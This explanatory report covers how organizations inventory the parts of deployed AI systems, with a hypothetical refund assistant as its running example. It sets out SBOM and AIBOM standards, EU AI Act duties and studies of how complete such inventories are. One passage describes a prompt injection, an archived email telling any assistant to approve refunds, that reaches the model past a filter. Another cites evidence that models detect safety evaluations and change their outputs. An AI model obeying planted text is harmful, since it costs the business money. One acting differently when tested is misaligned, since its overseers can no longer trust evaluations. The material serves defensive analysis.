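# Accounting for the Parts of a Deployed AI System That Nobody Understands

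## The parts of a deployed AI system and the ways a part can be unknown

A deployed AI system is a product or service in everyday use that depends on at least one trained model. The model usually works with databases that supply it with documents, other software that acts on its output, written instructions that steer it, and ordinary program code that connects them. A component, or part, is anything in the system that engineers can replace separately and that affects what the system does. Some parts are unexplained, meaning that people can observe their behavior but nobody can explain how they work well enough to predict what they will do in new conditions. An organization that wants to use a system with unexplained parts has to decide whether to go ahead despite them.

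Incomplete understanding of software predates AI. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on software security, that defenders have never had complete source code, complete documentation or a complete view of what their software depends on. Dykstra also recalls that the computer scientist Ken Thompson demonstrated four decades ago that an attacker can plant unwanted behavior in exactly the layer of software where inspection stops. With traditional software, engineers could at least trace surprising behavior back through the code, but a trained model is a statistical object whose behavior people have to characterize from the outside. Models also now write code, run tools and summarize evidence, so parts that nobody can explain produce some of the software and some of the explanations of it.

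### A refund assistant

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI system to handle refund requests. The system can issue up to 500 refunds a day of at most $200 each, for a maximum of $100,000 a day.

A customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Ordinary code, explicit instructions that a computer follows line by line, receives the message and attaches the customer's account number. The shop's developers wrote most of this code. An AI coding tool wrote the rest, and the developers accepted it after it passed their tests.

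The code sends the message to a filter for suspicious messages, a small model that the shop trained on its own old mail. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them until the function gives good results on examples. The filter gives the kettle message a low score on a scale from 0 to 1, so the message passes.

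Retrieval comes next, which means fetching documents while the system runs and adding them to what the model reads. The code searches the shop's policies and archived customer emails, and finds the rule on damaged goods and two earlier emails from the same customer. It joins these to the new message and the prompt, which is the shop's standing written instructions.

All this text then goes to a language model, which reads text and generates more of it. A vendor hosts the model on its own machines. The shop has also paid to have the model fine-tuned, which means trained further to change how it behaves, in this case on the shop's past chats with customers. The vendor stores the result as a small add-on to the original weights.

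The language model cannot look up an order or move money by itself, so it produces a tool call, a request in a fixed format that other software acts on. The code passes the first tool call to an order-lookup tool that another company runs, and the tool returns the price and the delivery date. After receiving these, the model produces a second tool call, for a refund of $64. The code checks the amount against the $200 limit and the day's count against the limit of 500, and then the payment tool sends the money. The model drafts a reply and the code emails it.

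The case of the cracked kettle involved nine separately replaceable parts: the code, the filter, the policies, the email archive, the prompt, the vendor's model, the fine-tune, the lookup tool and the payment tool. The shop built some of them and rents the others.

### How a part can be unknown

Accounting for a system's parts usually starts with a list. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and their dependencies. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency issued with agencies from thirteen other countries, compares it to a list of ingredients. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models, datasets and other AI components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) calls it an "SBOM for AI".

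A part can be missing from the list. Suppose the order-lookup company starts using a language model to match misspelled product names. The shop's list still has one line, "order lookup", and nobody at the shop knows that a second language model now affects refunds. Prompts are also easy to miss. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of these standing instructions, observes that each organization in a supply chain can add its own prompt but can see only its own. If the assistant begins to treat some customers worse than others, the shop cannot tell whether the cause is its own instructions, the vendor's, or the two together. Omitting a part is worse than listing it with blank details, because people take a missing entry to mean that the system doesn't contain that part. In its guidance, CISA expects a reader who hears of a newly reported flaw to check the list and, if the flawed component is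 not there, to conclude that the flaw does not affect them.

In other cases the part is on the list, but important facts about it are missing. Nobody recorded which version of the coding tool wrote the shop's date-handling code. The employee who selected the chats for the fine-tune has left, and no record of the selection remains. CISA tells authors to write "unknown provenance" for a component whose maker nobody can identify, instead of leaving a gap. The missing facts can also concern what a part is able to do. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposed inventory format for AI systems that act through tools, uses the term "capability opacity" for the lack of a reviewable account of what such a system can access, remember, change and delegate. The shop's list may include the payment tool's correct name and version even though nobody has checked whether its credentials also permit refunds to a card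 other than the one the customer used.

Sometimes a supplier knows a fact and withholds it. The vendor presumably knows what data it used to train its model, and may have commercial reasons not to say. A withheld fact leaves the same blank on the shop's list as a fact that nobody has, which is why CISA asks authors to state whether they do not know a piece of information or are withholding it. The remedy depends on which it is. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this sort of secrecy is a choice, which mandatory disclosure or audit rights can reverse. But disclosure yields only what the supplier knows, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that suppliers may be unaware of risks they have created. A downstream developer who cannot probe a supplier's model also has to base explanations on the supplier's, and *AI Supply Chains* (2025) illustrates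 how explanations become less accurate as they pass along the chain.

A part can be fully documented and still unexplained. The shop trained the filter itself, so it has the code, every training message and every weight. When the filter gives a polite question about a duplicate order a score of 0.91, the shop's engineers can reproduce the calculation exactly, but they cannot tell which other innocent messages will score as high. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) explains why access to the weights does so little to explain a network's behavior. Developers choose the general design and the learning procedure, but not the final values of the weights. The weights interact nonlinearly, so the effect of one depends on many others, and the abstract properties that a network has learned to represent often do not correspond to individual weights.

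The shop can test what a part does even if it cannot explain why, but the results may mislead if the part can recognize a test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites evidence that frontier models recognize safety evaluations with nearly 80 percent accuracy and adjust their outputs. An evaluator with full access to weights and training logs might therefore still not know how the model behaves in real use. This concern applies far more to the vendor's language model than to the shop's small filter.

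People can also understand every part of a system but not how the parts work together. The shop's filter checks each new message, but the email archive goes back to before the shop installed the filter. One old email contains an instruction for any automated assistant to approve the sender's refunds in full. The search retrieves that email and passes it to the language model without the filter ever checking it. The filter, the archive and the search all work as documented.

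An engineer who drew a diagram of the data flow would probably spot that hole. Problems in other combinations are harder to spot. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes AI supply chains as often "non-modular", meaning that joining components can produce effects that none of them has alone. It adds that the connections may change while the system runs, since one component's output can determine which components come next. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) similarly claims that when several AI agents work together, their joint behavior arises from their interaction, and inspecting any single agent will not reveal it. The general point predates both papers. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a glass of water. Someone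 who knew everything about water molecules, and had a computer that followed each one, would have "a mountain of computer tape" and no obvious way to find temperature or turbulence in it. To find some properties, then, people have to run the whole system and observe it at its own scale.

### Understood by whom, and for what?

Humphreys's article also gave the definition that most philosophical work on the subject starts from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The article was about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow in practice.

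Jenna Burrell, writing about machine learning in 2016, separated three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep systems secret on purpose. Most people lack the technical skill to read code. And learning algorithms, at the scale at which they are useful, work in ways that do not match human reasoning, so even a skilled reader with full access cannot follow them. When the source is a lack of skill, a system may be opaque only to some readers. The shop's payment code is opaque to its marketing staff, and the shop can solve that by hiring a programmer.

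Philosophers dispute how permanent the remaining opacity is. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, reserves the term "deep opacity" for cases in which even experts could not possibly find out what a system might do. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle and in practice, at least in core respects. Zednik is more cautious and reads "impossible" as impossible with a given amount of time, money and computing power, though better methods of analysis can achieve more with the same resources. That reading seems safer for anyone deciding about a real system, because it makes the extent of the opacity something to measure.

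Humphreys later extended the idea to neural networks, arguing that the machine builds its own internal representations, which people often cannot translate into human concepts. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion that scientists lose control of their own work. Ratti argues that control comes in degrees and that scientists keep a good deal of it over other components of a machine-learning system. Similarly, the shop cannot explain its filter's scores, but it chooses the training messages, the score above which a message goes to a human, and what happens to the customer in the meantime.

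Almost nobody meets the literal demand to know *all* the relevant elements of a complicated machine. So before anyone can act on the complaint that nobody understands a system, it has to specify who needs to understand the system and what they need to do with that understanding. Zednik bases the analysis on these two questions. In Zednik's example of a bank that uses a model to assess loan risk, the teller needs to know the format in which to type a date of birth. The back-office employee needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. A regulator needs to know whether the model has come to associate a foreign birthplace with risk, and the engineer needs to know which internal variables to change if it has. Several of these people need to know how the model's outputs relate to the world but don't need to look inside it.

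The same exercise for the refund assistant gives very uneven results.

| Who | What they have to do | What they need to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Contest a refusal | Which facts counted against the claim |
| Finance manager | Set aside money for errors | The refund limits, and whether the code really enforces them |
| Engineer | Stop a repeated mistake | Which part causes it, and what change would remove it |
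| Auditor | Check for unfair treatment | How outcomes differ between groups of customers, and why |
| Security lead | Rule out a trick nobody has tried yet | How the language model behaves on messages unlike any in the tests |

The finance manager can do the job without any theory of language models, but the security lead needs one if "rule out" is meant seriously, because that task requires predictions in new conditions, which an unexplained part does not allow. Specifying what the understanding is for makes the problem much smaller, but for some purposes nobody at the shop, the vendor or anywhere else understands enough.

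Dykstra sorts the purposes by the kind of understanding they require. Structural understanding is knowing what a system consists of, behavioral understanding is knowing what it does under given conditions, and causal understanding is knowing why a particular thing happened. Dykstra argues that when software acts with authority people have delegated to it, they also need to know what it is doing right now, what evidence supports trusting it and how far that evidence extends, and who can approve, challenge or reverse its actions. The shop might have a complete parts list and a long record of successful tests, but no one who could explain last Tuesday's wrong refund or who had agreed to bear the risk of it.

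Before the shop switches the assistant on, it needs evidence to answer four questions. Can it list the parts, including those its suppliers have added? How much of each part's behavior can anyone explain, and for which purposes is that enough? Where the explanation is incomplete, can the shop still limit how much harm a part does, or how often it fails? Can the shop record what remains unknown so that it affects the decision? It could do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It could also maintain a register of the gaps, with a named person responsible for each.

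## What inventory standards and laws ask developers to list

The form the shop fills in will partly determine what its inventory contains. Government agencies, standards groups and researchers have published sets of fields for such inventories. These sets are largely consistent in how they identify ordinary code but less consistent about models, and most have no field for prompts, for what a system may do, or for how well anybody understands a part.

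### The baseline for all software

CISA and its partner agencies published their minimum elements on July 29, 2026, to replace a 2021 list from another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The new list has 17 fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as who wrote it, when, and with which tool. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, license, dependencies, hash, and the algorithm that produced the hash. A hash is a short string that a standard algorithm computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so two organizations can compare hashes to check that they have the same file.

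The 2021 list covered only top-level components. CISA now asks for all components, including those nested inside other components, which engineers call transitive dependencies. It sets no minimum depth. An author can link to a supplier's own SBOM instead of copying its contents, provided that the reader can open the linked file. A complete list for the refund assistant would therefore include the language model inside the order-lookup tool, but the shop can list that model only if the lookup company tells the shop about it.

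CISA's rule that authors must separate unknown from withheld information is also new. It replaces a 2021 element called "known unknowns", which organizations found ambiguous. A recipient may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data about a component. But "withheld" covers only what the SBOM's own author is withholding. If the shop writes the list and the vendor refuses to reveal its training data, the correct entry is "unknown", because the shop is withholding nothing. A reader cannot tell from that entry that the vendor has the answer, so the shop has to add a note or the vendor has to supply its own SBOM.

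All of this is advice, and the agencies state that the elements create no new requirements. Some laws do impose requirements, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation.

CISA treats AI as software, so the 17 fields apply to AI systems too, but the agencies add no elements specific to AI. They acknowledge that the fields may not capture every component of an AI system, and they mention model cards and data cards, short documents describing a model or a dataset, as possible sources of useful information. They also let SBOM authors leave out non-code files, although authors may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. An SBOM could therefore omit the shop's prompt, refund policies and email archive and still meet the baseline.

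Hosted services add a further difficulty because a company that runs software on its own machines may change it many times a day, and each new version should have its own SBOM. CISA concedes that exchanging SBOMs at that rate could overwhelm both the company and its customers. The shop's vendor and the lookup company both run hosted services.

### What the G7 agencies added for AI

The fields specific to AI come from a companion document, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group released in May 2026. The G7 agencies intend it to supplement an ordinary SBOM, and they sort its elements into seven clusters.

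| Cluster | Elements | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when, and with which tool |
| System level properties | 9 | The components, how data moves between them, and the intended application |
| Models | 13 | Identity, producer, lineage, hash, training methods and license |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, contents, sensitivity and statistical properties |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a list of hardware |
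| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, and operating figures such as uptime |

These add up to 50 elements, but *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, counts 48.

"System data flow" is probably the most useful addition for the shop. It describes how data travels between components, from source to destination, and covers outside services, exchanges with the web and communication between agents. A reader couldn't learn from a list of the archive, the filter and the model that old emails bypass the filter, but an attentive one could learn it from an entry stating that archived emails go from the search directly to the model. The element therefore captures a little of how parts work together.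 How much it captures depends on who writes the entry, since the G7 agencies accept a link, a reference or a description.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group puts a model's lineage, the record of which models and datasets it came from, in the model description rather than in a separate element. The description also covers the model's capabilities, known limitations and software dependencies. It should name any earlier model that the developers fine-tuned or distilled (trained a new model to imitate). The producer field can hold several names, because one company may do the original training and another the fine-tuning. Someone who learns of a defect in a base model can use this information to find fine-tuned models that may have inherited it, although the lineage is recorded in free text, which software will have trouble searching.

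The guidance also asks for hashes of models and datasets. A model's hash can cover its weights, so two parties can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same model, but the hash gives no information about what the model does. An author without access to the file should list the hash as unknown, which will usually be the case for a model on a vendor's machines.

The G7 group's list has no separate element for system prompts. It includes defenses against prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read) among its examples of security controls, but it never asks for the prompts themselves. A developer could enter a prompt as one of the "other software tools and components" but would have no reminder to do so.

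The elements also don't record how well people understand a part. The closest are the security metrics, such as measurements of how well a model resists manipulation, and the known weaknesses listed in the model description. Both cover what somebody has already found. The shop could list every weakness it knows of in its filter, and readers could still be unaware that nobody can predict the filter's scores on new messages.

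The agencies agreed that a system's level of autonomy matters for security, since knowing it would help in judging how much damage a compromise could do. They did not make it a separate element, noting that jurisdictions may handle it in other ways, including through safety requirements. The shop could therefore fill in all 50 elements without stating directly that its assistant pays refunds with no human approval.

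### How two file formats store the records

Organizations mostly exchange SBOMs in two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) comes from the Linux Foundation and is an international standard. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security foundation. Both can now list models and datasets.

SPDX added fields for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer group considered 103 candidate fields and settled on 36. (It also gives a breakdown of 20 for AI models and 18 for datasets, which makes 38.) Only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields are compulsory. Models and datasets are elements in the same file as ordinary software packages, and typed relationships connect them, so a program can trace an application to a model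 and then to its training data. Other fields record the model's type, training settings, performance measurements, limitations and known biases.

One optional field, "modelExplainability", comes closer to addressing understanding than anything in the G7 list. Rajbahadur and colleagues match it to what practitioners they interviewed wanted to know about a model's behavior and features. But it is a single field about the model, with no structure for recording who needs an explanation, for what decision, or where the explanation fails.

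The group deliberately limited what it asked developers to list. Practitioners resisted early drafts that tried to capture everything, and most of their organizations do not keep such detailed records. A comprehensive AIBOM for a self-driving car could also run to several gigabytes. The group created one field for documented biases instead of listing every possible bias. This makes the form easier to complete, but a blank field could mean either that the developers looked for biases and found none or that they never looked.

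Rajbahadur and colleagues compared their fields with existing rules and found that the fields covered 13 of the 14 items that the EU AI Act requires when a company registers a high-risk system or tests one before sale. The missing item was the list of parties involved in testing. The fields also covered all 46 requirements that the researchers extracted from eight earlier studies, and everything they looked for in US and EU medical-device rules. People involved in the project did this mapping, though they asked two working groups to review part of it. The mapping shows that developers can record the required information in these fields, but not whether they have it. In a trial at a large software company, automatic collection from public sources filled only 40 percent of the fields for other companies' models.

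Version 3.0 suits models that developers train once and then ship. The group deferred coverage of prompts, agents and documents retrieved at runtime to version 3.1, and was still preparing a release candidate at the time of the paper.

CycloneDX arranges much the same information differently. *Minimum Elements*, a developer's draft, maps proposals from Germany's cybersecurity agency onto CycloneDX fields. A model is a component of type "machine-learning-model", with a model card describing how the developers trained it. Each training dataset is a separate component of type "data", and any datasheet appears as a link to outside documentation. The shop's filter and the old mail that trained it would therefore be two components.

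### Proposals for systems that act

The refund assistant is an agent, an AI system that acts through tools, and for an agent the list of ingredients leaves out much of what matters. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) gives the example of tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The paper explains that these servers are installed packages that also present the model with tool names, plain-language descriptions, parameter formats and approval steps, all of which directly affect which tools the model calls and how. Somebody who rewrites a tool's description can therefore change how the agent behaves without changing its code. The paper proposes a "Semantic MCP-BOM" to record this information.

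Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, proposes a broader Agent Bill of Materials. It adds to an SBOM the model weights and fine-tuning data, the agent's initial prompts and memory, and the tool servers that can add new text to the model's input. A valid record must include the system prompt's source and a hash of the prompt as it loads, so a reader could at least detect a change to the prompt. Tool entries list permissions and may give the date of the last security review.

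Chu also proposes a certificate for customers who cannot compute the hash. The vendor would issue it to tie the model's name to a specific version of its service, much as a web certificate ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. The shop could then verify that the vendor had vouched for this version, but it would still have to trust the vendor not to change what runs behind it. Chu has released a reference schema and a program that checks records against it. The format is not yet a ratified standard, and generating the records automatically remains an open problem.

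*AgentRiskBOM*, which Srimonti Dutta and Akshata Kishore Moharir designed, refers to an existing SBOM or AIBOM for software and models. It adds fields for the agent's level of autonomy, the most dangerous tool it can use, the scope of its credentials, what it keeps in memory, which other agents it can hand work to, which actions need human approval, and what it logs. Whoever fills in the record can mark a field as unknown or not applicable. Prompts appear as hashes, so a company can keep the text private. For the refund assistant, the record would show that the agent can send money, that the code caps each refund at $200, and that no human approves the payment.

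Dutta and Moharir tested AgentRiskBOM by filling in records for 13 open-source agents, including the coding agent OpenHands and the multi-agent framework AutoGen. All 13 records fitted the schema. They then scored four kinds of inventory on 16 capabilities, giving half a point for partial coverage. SBOMs scored 1, AIBOMs 1.5, machine-learning bills of materials 2, and AgentRiskBOM 14. The margin is less impressive than it looks because Dutta and Moharir chose the capabilities themselves. AgentRiskBOM was designed to record 13 of them, such as credential scope and approval steps, and they gave every other format zero on those 13.

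A second comparison has the same weakness. Dutta and Moharir wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories and checked whether each kind of inventory had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. AgentRiskBOM exposed 100 percent of the applicable categories, compared with 10.5 percent for a view resembling an SBOM and 20.9 percent for one resembling an AIBOM. Nobody attacked any of the agents, so the figures measure only whether each inventory has the relevant fields and do not show that reviewers who use AgentRiskBOM catch more problems.

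In the third test, Dutta and Moharir made 33 random changes to the records, such as adding a tool, raising the level of autonomy or removing an approval step, and a comparison program identified all 33 correctly. This helps with reviewing a new version before release, but the program only compares declarations. If the lookup company adds a language model to its tool without announcing it, nobody edits the shop's record and the program reports no change.

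The contents of the 13 records may be more informative than the format's scores. Seven of the agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools. Coding agents averaged 34.6 and retrieval-based agents averaged 21.0 on a 100-point scale of how well investigators could reconstruct an incident. Dutta and Moharir computed an overall risk score with two formulas. The two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but an agent received the same label, such as "moderate" or "elevated", from both formulas only 46 percent of the time. They recommend using the score to decide which agents to review first and advise against using it as a certificate of safety.

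### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems but prescribes no inventory format. As Friedman and Leiserson summarize Annex IV, the documentation has to describe the system's architecture, software components, training methods, training datasets, data origins and testing procedures. Much of this overlaps with the G7 clusters, and the law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following the voluntary guidance could help companies meet some of their duties under the Act.

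Those duties now start later than legislators first planned. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, entered into force on July 27, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement of the high-risk rules as the package's most consequential change. According to the law firm VdA, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to high-risk systems embedded in products, including as safety components, from August 2, 2028.

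The Act's high-risk rules may never apply to the refund assistant. The stand-alone category covers the uses listed in Annex III. Chu observes that Annex III does not list autonomous agents as such, so most deployed agents fall outside the rules.

Article 53 of the Act is more likely to help the shop. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. The documentation must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and size, the form of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025. ComplexDiscovery reported that the EU's AI Office still takes up its full enforcement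 role on August 2, 2026, despite the delay to the high-risk rules.

If the vendor sells its model in the EU, the shop can therefore expect an account of where the training data came from, but not the data itself, since Article 53 also protects trade secrets. Chu adds that the rules on general-purpose models focus on training data and copyright and do not address the tools a model uses while running. Those rules would not require the order-lookup company to tell the shop about a language model inside its service.

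### What an inventory is good for

In their memo, Friedman and Leiserson argue for AIBOMs mainly on practical grounds. When somebody discovers a corrupted dataset or a compromised model, an organization with good records can quickly find out whether it is affected. Sellers also have a reason to choose better components when buyers can see where those components came from. Friedman is a committed supporter of the approach, having spent more than a decade promoting SBOMs at NTIA and CISA.

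In their memo, Friedman and Leiserson nonetheless criticize the G7 list, arguing that elements nobody has to provide cannot serve as a minimum. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different organizations to fill in consistently. As a starting point for discussion, they propose 21 more basic fields for datasets and models, on top of a full SBOM. Their list would be easier to standardize and includes a separate field for lineage. But it covers less about behavior, because they postpone fields for a model's intended uses and guardrails until people agree on the vocabulary, and they include no field for prompts.

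Friedman and Leiserson expect the fields for training data and lineage to often be empty for the models that most companies use, because many of the largest commercial developers treat this information as a trade secret. They would keep the fields anyway and have authors record each gap explicitly, hoping that customer pressure will change what suppliers disclose. In the meantime, they suggest contracts that oblige a supplier to know what is in its product and to answer questions about it. The payment card industry already requires an inventory of software components in a similar way. The weakness, they acknowledge, is that customers never see the records and have to rely on the supplier's assurance that they exist.

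Supporters of inventories largely accept the objection that a list does not itself make a system secure. Friedman and Leiserson write that the records do not, in themselves, significantly improve a customer's security, and that an AIBOM cannot capture a system's state or behavior at a particular moment. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" and proposes connecting it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

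That remedy works when somebody has found a flaw and published it, because a scanner can then match the flaw to a component. It helps much less with an unexplained part, where the worry is behavior nobody has found yet. The shop can still use the inventory to identify which suppliers to question and which systems to check once a problem comes to light.

### Three entries for the refund assistant

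The shop can combine these proposals in one record. The entries below take the unknown values from CISA's approach, the data flow from the G7 list and the authority row from the agent formats. All details are invented.

| Field | Hosted language model | Fine-tune | Order-lookup tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | The vendor | The shop chose the data; the vendor ran the training | The lookup company |
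| Version | Release 4.1, according to the vendor | Add-on 3 | Unknown; the company gives no version numbers |
| Hash | Unknown; the shop has no access to the weights | Add-on: unknown, because the vendor stores it. Training file: on record | Service: unknown. Tool description: on record |
| Lineage or contents | Unknown; the vendor declined to answer | Release 4.1 plus 12,000 past chats; reason for choosing these chats unknown | Unknown; the shop has asked whether it contains a model |
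| Data flow | Receives the prompt, the customer's message and retrieved text; returns tool calls and replies | Same as the hosted model | Receives an order number; returns the price and delivery date |
| Authority | Can request order lookups and refunds | None of its own | Can read orders |

Because the hash in the first entry is unknown, the vendor could alter the weights and keep the name "release 4.1", and the shop's record would still look correct. The shop can detect changes to the training file and the lookup tool's description by itself, since it has both and can compute their hashes again to compare with the record.

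Because the record lists the lookup tool's contents as "unknown", anyone at the shop who hears of a flaw in a popular language model knows to ask the lookup company about it.

An entry for the shop's own filter would look better than any of these three because it would have no field marked "unknown", but the filter is also an unexplained part.

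## How complete inventories are when researchers measure them

Most of the "unknown" entries in the shop's record concern parts that somebody else made. Several groups of researchers have measured how common such gaps are elsewhere. They mostly studied public models and published source code, so there is much less evidence about the systems that companies run.

### Public models

The largest count covers Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, started from 2,942,466 public model records and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. For each model, they ran an AIBOM generator from OWASP, which gathers what it can from the model's page, settings files and model card and writes it to a CycloneDX file. They did not fill in missing information by hand because they wanted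 to measure the gaps.

The generator also scores each file out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories, and a file earns points in each category in proportion to the fields it fills. The file then loses 10 percent of its total if two or three "critical" fields are missing, or 20 percent if four or more are. It also loses 5 percent if five or more "important" fields are missing. The last column below shows the points available multiplied by the average share of fields filled.

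| Category | Points available | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields the file format requires | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic identity, such as name, version and license | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model card, such as datasets and limitations | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| Links to code, papers and downloads | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

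The points add up to about 57. A 5 percent penalty would reduce that to about 54, close to the mean score of 54.31. Scores ranged only from 46.60 to 68.70, and the generator rated even the 269 files with the top score only moderately complete.

The required fields are 100 percent complete, but none of them describes the model. They hold the name of the file format, the version of its specification, and the file's own serial number and version, all of which the generator writes itself. A buyer who checks only that a supplier's AIBOM is valid therefore learns almost nothing about what is in the product.

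The fields specific to AI were filled in much less often. A license appeared in 73.14 percent of the files and a training dataset in 39.35 percent. Only 16.74 percent listed technical limitations, and 9.76 percent had an assessment of safety risks. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 of those descriptions (0.22 percent) were more than placeholder text. The score counts a field with placeholder text as filled, so 54 out of 100 is probably too high.

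Some fields were empty in every file, including those for intended use, ethical considerations and explainability. The generator is probably more responsible for this than the publishers. Among nearly 98,000 models, some publishers surely wrote down what their model was for, and the generator most likely never copies that text into the right field. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction logic may affect which fields appear. The figures for limitations and safety risks could be too low for the same reason.

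Files that included one kind of documentation tended to include others. Of the files that listed a dataset and linked to a research paper, 49.04 percent also listed limitations, compared with 7.16 percent of those that did neither. Someone choosing between two public models could use a linked paper as a quick sign that other records exist, although the study does not establish that writing a paper causes better documentation.

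None of this measures the inventory of a deployed system. A company may keep better records than it publishes. A deployed system also includes prompts, tools and ordinary code, which there is no reason to list on a model's page. The study also does not cover hosted models like the one the shop rents. Publishing a model's weights does not necessarily fill the gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

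### Filling in the form from inside an organization

The closest evidence on a system in use comes from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed an AIBOM with ten categories of information, applied it to the laboratory's internal AI platform, and completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that Meta had not published or that nobody at the laboratory could verify. Filling in the form by hand took too much work to repeat for many models.

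Nathanson and colleagues recommend accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer and recording how confident the author is in each entry. They also recommend separate questions for developers and deployers, since an organization that only runs a model cannot describe its training but knows how it configured its servers. Because a list does not show how parts interact, they then turned to automated tests of the model files. In one trial, their program detected a single changed byte in part of a model and did not load it. These lessons come from one laboratory and one family of models, and the published account does not include a count of how many fields stayed empty.

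Software can do better when it has access to a project's own training records. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) connected their generator to MLflow, a program that logs the settings and results of training runs. A language model read the code and documentation and wrote the descriptive fields. They tried this on eight open-source projects and rated 59 percent of the 124 resulting fields as perfect and 32 percent as good.

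These figures can't be compared with the 40 percent of fields that Rajbahadur and colleagues' trial filled from public sources, because Pepe and colleagues rated only the quality of the fields their tool produced. They had themselves also added the MLflow logging to the projects. The tool did best with settings and measurements that it could copy directly. Limitations were harder to document because the information often wasn't in the project's files. The language model also sometimes invented details, which are harder to notice than a blank field because a reader has no reason to question a fluent entry.

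### What companies publish about their products

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked at products instead of model files. They searched public sources for 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17 percent. Eight of the 45 facts concerned safety and evaluation, and for those they found nothing for 135 of 240 entries, or 56 percent.

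The gaps were largest for platforms that businesses use to build their own agents, where 66 percent of the safety fields had no public information. For chat products, the figure was 44 percent. The researchers found information in all eight safety fields only for Claude Code. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a system card, a developer's report on a system's risks and tests, that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it.

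An empty field may mean that a company never ran a test or that it keeps the results private, and an outsider cannot tell which. Staufer and colleagues distinguish "None found" from "None", which they use only when they have confirmed that something does not exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The index also shows why even a cooperative supplier may be unable to complete the record. HubSpot supplies a platform for building agents, OpenAI supplies the models, and a business customer sets up the agent. HubSpot cannot foresee everything its customers will do, and those customers cannot inspect how the models work.

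A second index, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scores 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The organizers changed the indicators between those editions and made several stricter, which may explain some of the fall. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes the change in indicators but still concludes that some companies have become less open, citing Meta's drop from 60 to 31.

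The index's history partly supports Friedman and Leiserson's hope that outside pressure can improve disclosure. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 14 companies submitted reports for the 2024 edition, which included new information. The later fall suggests such gains may not last when disclosure is voluntary.

### Finding parts by reading the code

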